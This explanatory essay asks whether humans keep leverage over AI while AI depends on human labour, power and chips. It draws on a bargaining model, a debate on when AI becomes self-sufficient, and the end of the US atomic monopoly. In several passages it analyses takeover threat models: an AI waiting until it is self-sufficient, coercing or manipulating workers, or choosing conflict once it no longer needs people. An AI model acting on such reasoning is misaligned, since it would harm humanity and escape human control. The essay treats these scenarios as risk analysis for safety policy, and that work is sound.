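# Irreversible loss and unequal stakes when AI stops depending on humans

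## What leverage do humans have over AI, and what would end it?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and software agents, is a very long list of numbers that does nothing until specialised chips in a data centre process it. People make those chips, build the data centres, run the power stations and replace whatever breaks. An AI system could be better than every human at intellectual work and still shut down if enough electricians and engineers stopped working.

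This gives people leverage, meaning the ability to change another party's conduct by withholding something it needs or by penalizing it. Some writers on AI safety hope to use this leverage during the dependence window, a stretch of years that may come in which AI is capable enough to matter but still needs humans. People could then insist on safety as a condition of their cooperation. A common comparison is with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That monopoly ended without a nuclear war, which is reassuring if AI's dependence on people ends in a similar way. The likelihood of that depends partly on what gives people leverage.

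### Withholding and imposing costs

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) splits human leverage over AI into what AI systems lose when people stop supplying them with labour, chips and power, and the damage people can do to them if relations break down. These work differently, though they are easy to confuse because switching off a data centre feels like an attack. Refusing to repair a power transformer hurts its users only if they have nobody else to repair it, while blowing it up hurts them either way.

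Mohseni puts both into a bargaining model in which humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. (The model treats the AI as if it pursued goals, and makes no claim about its inner life.) Three quantities matter here:

- θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could keep up with no human help, so 1 − θ measures its dependence.
- γ is the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose to human retaliation if bargaining failed.
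- x_h is the share of the resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.

An AI that cares nothing for humans will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

Suppose the AI could maintain 70% of its output without people, and people could destroy another 5%. A breakdown in cooperation would then reduce its output by 35%, so it would give up at most 35% of the resources to avoid one. If people need 40%, it would not accept any deal that gave them enough. An AI whose goals included human welfare might leave them more, but its goals would then be protecting them, rather than their leverage.

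The two terms can shrink in different ways. Dependence can end completely, because once θ reaches 1 humans have nothing left to withhold. The power to do damage need not disappear, but it gives humans less leverage unless it grows as fast as the AI does, because what matters is the damage relative to what the AI can produce. Losing one data centre matters far less to a system that has three thousand than to one that has three. Greater capability does not directly reduce dependence, since an AI could become a thousand times more productive and still need people for half its output. Mohseni therefore advises monitoring dependence as well as capability, by tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires humans.

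The model assumes that AI's independence from humans rises with its capability. Mohseni allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on humans need not end.

### What AI needs people for today

Electricity comes first, because without it everything else stops at once. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS of whether the United States has enough skilled tradespeople, estimates that building each megawatt of new data centre capacity takes about five person-years of labour, and each megawatt of new generation about six. At those rates, a one-gigawatt data centre and a matching power supply take about 11,000 person-years. Electricians alone work around 1,800 hours per megawatt, nearly a full working year for one person. Even in the study's lowest scenario, the country needs roughly 63,000 skilled workers beyond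 the growth already expected.

Data centres also need millions of gallons of water a day for cooling, and the power plants that supply them use far more. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), two-thirds of the US data centres built since 2022 are in regions already short of water, and disputes over it have broken out in Arizona, Spain and Singapore. These disputes are a small example of people using leverage, though against the companies that own the data centres rather than AI itself.

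AI also depends on people to replace its chips. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's long-run effects. Few supply chains have ever been as complicated as the one for AI chips. The mapping organisation Globaia plots around 400 places that the AI supply chain depends on. They include Spruce Pine in North Carolina, a source of the very pure quartz needed to make chips, and Veldhoven in the Netherlands, home of the company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. At many steps, only a few firms can do the work, and their engineers learned much of what they know on the job and never wrote it down.

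AI depends on people for some of these things more immediately than for others. If people cut the power, a data centre stops when its backup supply runs out. If they only stop making chips, the existing ones keep working for years, but computing capacity stops growing.

### Why killing everyone now would be suicide for AI

An AI that wiped out humanity tomorrow would probably not outlive it by much. AI Impacts made this argument in reply to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answered that if this happened, the AI would lose too, because the power plants would have no operators and the chip factories no engineers.

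A sufficiently clever AI could perhaps work out how to do all those jobs, but it would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would find it much easier to notice an AI running its own chip factory than one lying about its aims. To keep the right workers going until it had learned their trades, it would have to force or persuade a great many people in many countries. An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts grants that murder-suicide happens among humans, but replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

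A reader of the post complained that its author never tried to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so overlooked partial fixes. The complaint has some force. A handful of chips wired to solar panels, with a few remotely operated robots to scavenge parts, would need no grid and no new chips for a long time, and keeping them running is a much smaller job than running an industrial civilisation. It still requires robots that can strip, wire and mend things in places nobody prepared for them, so the post's argument holds only while robots are too clumsy to do that work.

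In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, describes a project that arrived at the same requirement by asking how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. The project found that killing everyone would be hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. An AI trying to cause extinction would therefore have to keep working after the society that supplied it had collapsed. Vermeer's team lists the ability to operate without human support as one of four things the AI would need.

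All of this counts against killing everyone early. It gives no protection from an AI that waits.

### Self-sufficient AI

The AI would be waiting to become self-sufficient, which Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines as having enough physical infrastructure to maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She proposed the milestone because arguments over whether "artificial general intelligence" has already arrived were making no progress.

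Maintenance would require robots that can repair power lines, buildings and eventually one another. It would be harder for the systems to copy themselves. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that they might begin by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build data centers and power stations to run them. Over longer periods, they would also have to find substitutes for whatever ran short and protect themselves against hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

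Being able to replace people is not enough to meet the definition. AI might be able to maintain the grid through robots while people still did the work because nobody had handed it over. If those people all died, the AI might not manage to build the robots before the power failed. There could therefore be a period when AI is able to replace people but hasn't yet, and people could in principle prolong it by keeping certain jobs for themselves. Cotra doubts that they will. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment makers to race to automate, and thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years. She also expects a stage when robots are everywhere, a few humans are still at work, and nobody can tell how replaceable those humans are.

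### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years of January 2026, and that it is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks this far too soon. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, give these odds:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | more likely than not | – |
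| Within 20 years | – | under 10% |
| Median | within 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | – | 10 to 20% |

Lee thinks no robot on sale comes close to the human hand, which has many touch sensors, moves precisely, and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make useful workers out of machines that manufacturers already know how to build. She admits that she would want to know more about robotic touch.

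Lee's second worry is repair. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory, which no business can accept. His example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well when he saw them at a university six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

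Cotra and Lee come closer to agreeing on scale. Cotra asked whether, if everyone accepted a robot body as good enough and output was doubling each year, we should simply expect the doubling to continue. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production gets going. But he estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to the 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots he thinks are needed to replace people. He also expects people to keep doing the last 1% of many jobs, such as being on site when a machine jams at a Chilean mine that supplies a mineral AI needs.

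The remaining dispute is about tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. Lee imagines every semiconductor worker vanishing while the machines and textbooks stay behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replies that firms will train AI on this knowledge because automating those workers is profitable, and that a more generally intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She adds that AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing small self-replicating machines closer to biology. Lee thinks that could also take decades.

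Both named the number and quality of humanoid robots as something to watch, and the number has jumped. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites counts by the market research firm IDC showing that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Another firm, Counterpoint Research, puts the year's total so far above 38,000, according to an early December report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Lee had said that a rapid takeoff in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would be a sign he was wrong.

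Most humanoid robots are not yet doing real work. About 70% of the first-half shipments went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. The other 7,500 or so went into real work, compared with roughly 3,000 in all of 2025. Sellers notes that each working robot does one task in one controlled area, such as moving boxes in a Georgia warehouse or loading sheet metal at a BMW plant, where the robots worked for 11 months before their maker retired them. The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production in factories or supply chains through 2028.

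IDC forecasts more than 750,000 shipments a year by 2030. At a constant 750,000 a year, reaching 100 million robots, the bottom of Lee's range, would take more than a century. If shipments doubled every year after 2030 and no robots wore out, the total would reach 100 million in about 2037. The date therefore depends heavily on whether shipments keep doubling, which in turn depends on the robots' hands and repair costs. The evidence so far favours Cotra's view of how fast factories can produce robots and Lee's view of how little the robots can do.

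### Control without self-sufficiency

Humans could lose their leverage well before either forecast comes true. Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and suggests weaker ones, defined by how many humans an AI population needs and whether they have to be experts. She asked Lee to picture unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces and doing whatever an AI told them. Lee thought this possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. Cotra could imagine millions of robots with only thousands of people, while Lee thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

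Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number falls. The number matters because a plan that needs millions of people to cooperate is very hard to carry out against their will, while one that needs a few thousand could rely on coercion and willing defectors.

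Mohseni shows that if an AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut one another. Each ends up with only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would have had if bargaining had failed, however badly the AI needs the input. An engineer who alone knows how to fix a certain machine therefore has leverage, while an easily replaced worker taking instructions through an earpiece has almost none unless all such workers refuse together.

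Cotra similarly warns in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. They could manipulate or coerce those people into building what the systems need to become self-sufficient. She concludes that nobody should put off safety measures until self-sufficient AI plainly exists.

This leverage differs from the American atomic monopoly in two ways. First, its loss may be permanent. The United States kept its bombs when the Soviet Union built its own, whereas people whose labour AI no longer needs have nothing left to withhold, and after some point they may have no way to make themselves necessary again. Second, using the leverage hurts whoever uses it. People who cut off power, chips or maintenance also cut off the AI they have come to rely on, and the harm to them starts on the first day,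 long before they can know whether they are any safer.

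## What happened when the United States lost its atomic monopoly?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan within a month. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The Stanford historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that American intelligence had not expected a Soviet bomb for several more years. The United States now faced an enemy that would in time be able to destroy American cities, but neither country ever used a nuclear weapon against the other.

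People who find the comparison with AI reassuring have that outcome in mind. How reassuring it is depends on why things turned out well and how easily they could have turned out badly.

### From monopoly to parity

The Soviet test did not make the two countries equal. Parity in the number of warheads took another 29 years.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
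| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 |
| 1978 | 24,418 | 25,393 |

The American figures are official counts, most of which the government kept secret for decades. The counts up to 1961 come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and later ones from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, taken from a copy by the Indian disarmament group CNDP, *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

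Those estimates are less certain. Norris and Cochran (1997) point out in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* that the Soviet government published almost nothing about its own forces, and that American agencies often disagreed about them. Another series, Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, differs by only 180 warheads for 1975, though it may rest on the same research. The Soviet stockpile was then growing by about 2,000 warheads a year, so an error of that size would hardly change the date of parity.

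The Soviet Union was weaker in the 1950s than its warhead count suggests, because it had few ways to deliver those warheads to the United States. Norris and Cochran's count of Soviet intercontinental bombers begins in 1956, with 40 aircraft. American bombers could fly from bases in Europe, Asia and North Africa, while the Soviet Union had no bases near the United States. Even in 1962, by Holloway's figures, the United States had 203 intercontinental missiles on land and 144 on submarines, while the Soviet Union had 36 and 72.

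### How little the monopoly could do

For most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs and could not have used them quickly. As late as 1947 it had none assembled and ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the parts and would assemble the bombs and hand them over if needed. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994), a study of American nuclear policy, notes that the type of bomb in the 1948 stockpile took a crew of 39 more than two days to assemble. Only the largest bombers could carry it, and few of those had been modified to do so. President Truman also refused to tell military planners exactly how many bombs there were, so some of their war plans had far more targets than the country had bombs.

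In 1949 a committee of six officers under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon worked out what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. The plan they examined called for strikes on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. A year earlier, the whole American stockpile had been 50 bombs, fewer than one for each city. The committee made a generous assumption, that every bomb the plan called for would get through. On that basis, Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, expected the attack to:

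- kill up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people in those cities, and injure another 4 million;
- cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently;
- do severe damage to oil refining, which would leave Soviet forces short of fuel.

They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, though they would weaken as their supplies ran down. Most Soviet citizens would resent the United States more and fight harder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, broadly accepted these conclusions but treated the psychological ones as informed opinion.

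The committee still called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. Yet the war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 assumed that the Western allies would lose most of Western Europe. According to Holloway, they would then have held Britain and North Africa and fought their way back, much as they had in 1944 and 1945.

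The monopoly achieved just as little in diplomacy. In 1946 the United States, the Soviet Union and several other countries began negotiating at the United Nations to put atomic energy under international control. This was the closest anyone came to turning the monopoly into lasting safety, and it failed. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. He feared that the Americans would use theirs to pressure him, so he became more stubborn in negotiations to avoid looking weak. Holloway thinks the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. Truman never explicitly threatened to use it against the Soviet Union. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, but they could not carry atomic bombs.

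Losing the atomic monopoly did the United States little harm partly because the monopoly had given it so little. The case is therefore less useful as evidence of what happens when somebody loses leverage that works, which weakens the comparison even before we consider AI itself.

### The American response

The United States responded to the Soviet test by building many more weapons and much more powerful ones. The hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed developing it, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. Truman approved it anyway and announced the decision on 31 January 1950. The first full test, in November 1952, released the energy of 10 million tons of TNT, more than 700 times as much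 as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union matched the design in November 1955, so the American monopoly on the hydrogen bomb lasted three years.

Truman also asked officials to study what the Soviet test meant. Their paper, NSC-68, reached him in April 1950. It predicted that by 1954 or 1955 the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear strike on the United States, and it called for a rapid build-up of all the armed forces. Such a build-up looked unrealistic until North Korea invaded the South in June. The American defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953. Truman had already ordered more uranium and plutonium for bombs in late 1949, and ordered further increases in 1950 and 1952. Njolstad estimates that nuclear forces took 3% of the country's economic output in fiscal 1952, the highest share of the Cold War.

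Some senior officers in the early 1950s favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. President Eisenhower publicly rejected the idea in 1954.

The build-up kept the United States far ahead, with about 12 warheads for every Soviet one in 1955 and nearly 8 in 1962. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead. The Soviet government was secretive and exaggerated its strength, and American air force intelligence predicted in 1955 that the Soviet Union would soon have far more bombers than the United States. A similar scare about missiles followed the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. By the summer of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the "missile gap" favoured the United States.

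However, superiority did not restore the position the United States held in 1948. Robert Norris argues in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013) that the Soviet Union eventually matched each technical advance, and that the United States could neither keep its lead nor take advantage of it.

Losing the monopoly may also have weakened the American position in Korea. In late 1950 Chinese leaders debated whether to send troops against the American-led forces there. Opponents feared that the United States would use atomic bombs, and supporters replied that China's alliance with the Soviet Union, now a nuclear power, would deter the Americans. China entered the war, though Holloway doesn't claim that this argument settled the matter. He also thinks the Communist victory in China did more than the Soviet bomb to persuade Stalin to back the original invasion of South Korea.

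### How mutual vulnerability produced deterrence

To deter an attack, a country has to make a believable threat that the attacker will lose more than it gains. In 1949 neither side could do this very well. The Soviet Union had one bomb and no good way to get it to America, while Harmon's committee doubted that the American arsenal could defeat the Soviet Union. A system of mutual deterrence took more than a decade to develop.

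Hydrogen bombs raised the damage that even a few weapons could do. Winston Churchill wrote to Eisenhower in 1954 that four or five of them would kill several million people in London. Air defences that stopped 95% of an attack would have saved most of a country from atomic bombs, but if a large force attacked with hydrogen bombs, the 5% that got through could be enough to ruin the country.

Leaders also had to know that their opponents understood this. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders what nuclear war and its fallout would do, including to the country that started it. Nikita Khrushchev, who was becoming the dominant Soviet leader, went home encouraged that the other side was probably just as frightened. Holloway says the danger of nuclear war had become "common knowledge", meaning that each leader knew it, knew that the others knew it, and so on. A leader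 with this knowledge has less reason to fear that an opponent will start a war expecting to win it without heavy losses.

Mutual fear was not enough to keep either side safe, because whoever struck first could still gain a large advantage. Suppose each side has 100 bombers parked on airfields and could destroy 90 of the other's in a surprise attack. Neither government wants a war, but each would much rather start one than have its bombers destroyed on the ground. If one side suspects an attack, it has a reason to attack first, and the other side knows this and becomes more nervous too. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In the 1950s, both militaries planned to strike first if they saw an attack coming.

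Holloway gives several reasons why this never led to war. Striking just before the enemy does requires accurate warning, and a government that acted too early would start a war nobody intended. Neither side believed it could escape retaliation entirely. Political leaders also knew that their opponents dreaded war as much as they did.

A more lasting solution was to build second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack in large enough numbers to retaliate. Submarines were especially good for this because they were hard to find. Missiles in hardened underground silos were also difficult to destroy. If 20 submarine missiles with hydrogen bombs are sure to survive any attack, the attacker will lose up to 20 cities whether it strikes first or second, so the advantage of surprise largely disappears. The defender can also wait to find out whether a warning is real, because it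 no longer has to use its weapons immediately for fear of losing them.

Deterrence of this kind favours whoever already holds the thing in dispute. In 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to give up their rights in West Berlin, and told them that only madmen would start a world war to keep those rights. It would have been just as mad for the Soviet Union to start one to take them away. He let the deadline pass, then set another six-month deadline in 1961 and let that pass too.

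Many scholars concluded that once both sides had second-strike forces, there was no point in having more weapons than the other. *Rethinking the Bomb*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, calls this view the "nuclear revolution". The article accepts its main point, that hardly any political goal was worth a nuclear war, but shows that the United States did not behave as the theory predicts. American leaders spent about 15 years after the monopoly trying to stay well ahead, and accepted equal numbers only reluctantly around 1970. They then spent heavily on more accurate missiles and on ways of tracking Soviet submarines, which would have been most useful in a first strike. Soviet leaders came to doubt that they could keep a secure second-strike force indefinitely. The balance was therefore less settled than the theory implies.

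### Why the loss was survivable

When the Soviet Union tested its bomb, the United States lost only its position as the sole owner of atomic weapons. It kept all of its own weapons, and within a year its stockpile had grown from 170 to 299.

Eventually, each side could also ruin the other. American leaders disliked this, but it meant that the Soviet Union had as much reason to avoid a war as they did. If the Soviet Union alone had been able to do serious damage, the Americans would have had to rely on its restraint.

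Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union needed to destroy the other. They competed over Berlin, Korea and influence around the world, and either could lose in one of these places and still survive as a country. In a 1953 policy paper, the Eisenhower administration expected a long rivalry in which both sides would be reluctant to start a general war. Khrushchev declared in 1956 that war with the capitalist powers was no longer inevitable. It would have been much harder to deter an opponent that could get what it wanted only by destroying the other side.

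The Americans also had time to respond. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until late December. It had about five bombs in 1950, and few intercontinental bombers until around 1956. The United States learned of the Soviet bomb roughly six years before the Soviet Union had a serious ability to use it on American cities. If the Soviet Union had gone from its first test to thousands of missiles in six months, there would have been no time for NSC-68 or the spending that followed it, and very little for leaders on either side to learn to live with the danger.

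### The Cuban crisis and false alarms

The most dangerous known moment came 13 years after the monopoly ended. In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, along with about 50,000 troops and smaller battlefield nuclear weapons. The American government, which had not been told, discovered the launch sites on 15 October. President Kennedy considered air strikes and an invasion, then announced a naval blockade on 22 October. Khrushchev agreed six days later to withdraw the missiles.

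Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later reported that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at between one in three and even. Kennedy knew as much about the American side of the crisis as anyone, but he was guessing under great strain, and a war might have stopped short of a nuclear exchange. Even if he overstated the danger tenfold, the chance of war was still 3 to 5% in less than two weeks.

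Holloway thinks Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to protect it from invasion, but probably more to improve the Soviet position against the United States, which had far more missiles that could reach its enemy. The crisis therefore grew partly out of American superiority, which outlasted the monopoly and gave the Soviet Union a reason to take risks to catch up. That superiority had also led Kennedy's officials to explore a limited first strike against Soviet nuclear forces during the Berlin dispute the year before. The years between the American monopoly and stable deterrence, when the Soviet Union was catching up, were very dangerous.

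Norris thinks it was lucky that the crisis did not come later, when both countries had large, mature forces. He compares the American posture to a coiled spring. The United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock until serious accidents in Spain and Greenland helped end the practice in 1968. After that, about a third of the bomber force waited on the ground, ready to take off within 15 minutes. The Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on alert, and Norris thinks it would have been extremely dangerous if both countries had done so.

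Deterrence gives much less protection against mistakes. It works by persuading a government that attacking would bring retaliation, but one that believes enemy missiles are already on their way may think that holding back will no longer prevent an attack. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into them. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the report was wrong and told his superiors so. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* counts more than a dozen times since 1945 when nuclear weapons were nearly used.

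A pessimist can argue that any of these dozen incidents might have ended in catastrophe with another person on duty, while an optimist can reply that people checked the evidence and held back each time, which suggests that the system could absorb some errors. Both could be right. If each of the 12 incidents had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them was about 54%. At 1% each, it was about 89%. Knowing that all 12 ended well does not tell us much about whether the risk per incident was closer to 5% or 1%.

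### What one surviving case can show

The same difficulty applies to the whole Cold War. Suppose one person in 1949 thought the end of the monopoly carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, and another thought it was 33%. Both thought nuclear war would probably be avoided, the first with 99% confidence and the second with 67%. The fact that it was avoided therefore favours the first view by a factor of only 0.99 divided by 0.67, or about 1.5. Someone who began by giving the two views equal weight should now give the first about 60%.

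Counting years in place of whole cases doesn't help as much as it might seem to. If the chance of nuclear war is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding one for n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Forty years passed between the Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. If the annual risk of nuclear war was 0.1%, the chance of avoiding one for that long was 96%. At 1% a year the chance was 67%, at 2% it was 45%, and at 5% it was about one in eight. Four decades without nuclear war make very high annual risks unlikely, but they don't show whether the arrangement was fairly safe or had a one-in-three chance of failing.

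The historical record is also biased towards survival, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it. This bias is probably small for the Cold War, since even an all-out nuclear war would likely have left some people to write about it. It would be much stronger for any event that could kill everyone.

We can learn little from most other nuclear-armed countries about what happens when a monopoly ends between two hostile rivals for the first time. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013*, count nine nations with nuclear weapons, and none has used them against another since 1945. But several of the nine are allies, and those that acquired the weapons later could learn from the Cuban crisis and decades of other countries' experience.

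Historians disagree about whether the bomb kept the peace. According to Njolstad, some think nuclear weapons were necessary for it, some think they were essentially irrelevant, some think they may have helped while creating a serious risk of disaster, and some think nobody can answer the question. If the weapons were irrelevant, the superpowers stayed at peace for some other reason, such as the memory of two world wars, and setting up mutual deterrence elsewhere would not be enough to keep the peace there.

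## Why might the end of AI dependence not lead to parity?

The United States kept its bombs when its atomic monopoly ended, and parity came because the Soviet Union built up the same power to do harm.

AI's dependence on people would end differently. Suppose the technicians who maintain a country's power stations can stop every data centre by going on strike. If robots learn to do the same maintenance, the technicians will keep their skills and can still strike, but they will lose their leverage because the data centres will keep running.

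Something like this happened to American horses. Mohseni notes that most of the country's horses and mules disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses could pull as hard in 1950 as in 1910, but farmers no longer needed them to.

American nuclear weapons gave the United States leverage over the Soviet Union only because of the damage they could do, and the Soviet Union did not reduce that damage by building its own. The Cold War is therefore evidence about two sides that can hurt each other, but it is little evidence about a side whose leverage came from being needed. Humans might still reach something like parity with AI if they could do it enough damage after it stopped needing them. Mohseni's bargaining model can be used to calculate how much damage would be enough.

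### The bargaining model

Mohseni wanted to test the hope that humans and AI will remain good partners because they need each other. Biologists call a relationship mutualistic if both partners do better than they would without each other. For humans, that means being better off than they were before AI.

The resources that humans and the AI divide could be land, energy or materials. The full model adds seven quantities to θ, γ and x_h, making ten in all:

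| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the share of resources that humans get |
| s | how productive resources are in human hands (1 before AI) |
| x_h | the share humans need to be as well off as before AI |
| x̄ | the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
| κ | the AI's capability: its output per unit of resources |
| θ | the fraction of its output the AI could keep up without humans |
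| γ | what the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |
| δ | what humans lose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of their pre-AI payoff |
| α | the AI's alignment: the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |
| p | the AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

The human payoff from a share x is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

so each extra bit of resources helps people less than the last. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. Now suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. People get back to 0.63 when 5x = 1, so they need a fifth of the resources, and x_h = 0.2.

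The AI produces κ(1 − x) as long as humans get at least x̄. If they get less, they can no longer do their part, and the AI produces only θκ(1 − x). Its own payoff is a weighted average of what it produces and how well humans do:

u_A(x) = (1 − α) × output + α × u_H(x)

If bargaining fails, each side gets its disagreement payoff. Humans get (1 − δ) times their pre-AI payoff, and an AI that cares nothing for humans gets κ(θ − γ), which is what it can produce alone minus the damage people do to it. Humans could lose a lot even without a war, because an AI that outbids them for land and electricity would leave them poorer than before.

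The division follows a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The two sides choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs, with each gain weighted by bargaining power. Neither side will accept less than its disagreement payoff, but the rule does not guarantee people as much as they had before they met the AI.

Suppose a mining company moves in next to a farming family and can halve their harvest by diverting their river. The family will accept any deal that leaves them more than half their harvest. If the company offers 60%, they are right to sign, and the deal is peaceful and voluntary, but they are still worse off than if the company had never come.

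### What an AI would pay for human help

Suppose an AI doesn't care about humans at all, humans cannot damage it, and it could keep up a share θ = 70% of its output alone. With a capability of 100, it would produce 70 without people. If it leaves them a quarter of the resources in return for their help, it produces 75, so it gains from the deal. If it leaves them 35%, it produces 65 and would do better alone. The most it will leave them is 1 − θ, or 30%.

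Mohseni's Theorem 1 generalises this. Without any care on the AI's part, some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exactly when

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

Humans have to receive a large enough share both to keep working and to match their old standard of living, so the larger of these two requirements sets the limit. If x̄ is 0.1 and x_h is 0.2, exchange can protect people only while θ is below 0.8. When θ is 0.85, the AI produces 85 alone but only 80 if it leaves humans the fifth they need.

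Capability cancels out. An AI with a capability of 1,000 compares 850 with 800 and makes the same choice.

Theorem 1 establishes when a good deal is possible, but humans may not get that deal. Theorem 2 covers an AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it acts faster or can wait longer. Such an AI picks the acceptable deal that suits it best. If the AI would rather pay x̄ than work alone, then as p approaches 1, the human payoff approaches the larger of the human disagreement payoff and the human payoff from x̄.

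If humans would lose half their old payoff in a breakdown, their disagreement payoff is 0.32. The share that keeps them working, 0.1, gives them 0.39, which is higher, so they get about 62% of what they had before AI. Even if θ is 0 and the AI can do nothing without people, it can end up paying them only enough to keep the power stations running.

Bargaining power makes a large difference in Mohseni's calculations. A mutually beneficial deal was possible without any care in 62% of the 16,384 combinations of values he tried, but humans got one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

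He also traced one path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, along with the damage humans would suffer in a breakdown. On that path x_h is a third, so a good bargain remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67. But humans fall below their old standard of living when θ is only about 0.34, so people who start worrying only when dependence ends could be far too late.

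### When only the power to do damage is left

Once θ reaches 1, an AI that doesn't care about humans gives up at most γ, so humans stay as well off as before only if γ is greater than x_h.

Suppose an AI has a capability of 100 and people could reduce its output by 30 units in a conflict, so γ is 0.3. Leaving them a quarter of the resources reduces its output by 25, which is less than it would lose in a conflict, and a quarter is more than the fifth they need. Now suppose the AI's capability triples to 300 while humans become no weaker in absolute terms and can still do 30 units of damage. γ falls to 0.1. Leaving humans even a fifth would now reduce the AI's output by 60, twice what it would lose in a conflict, so it would prefer the conflict.

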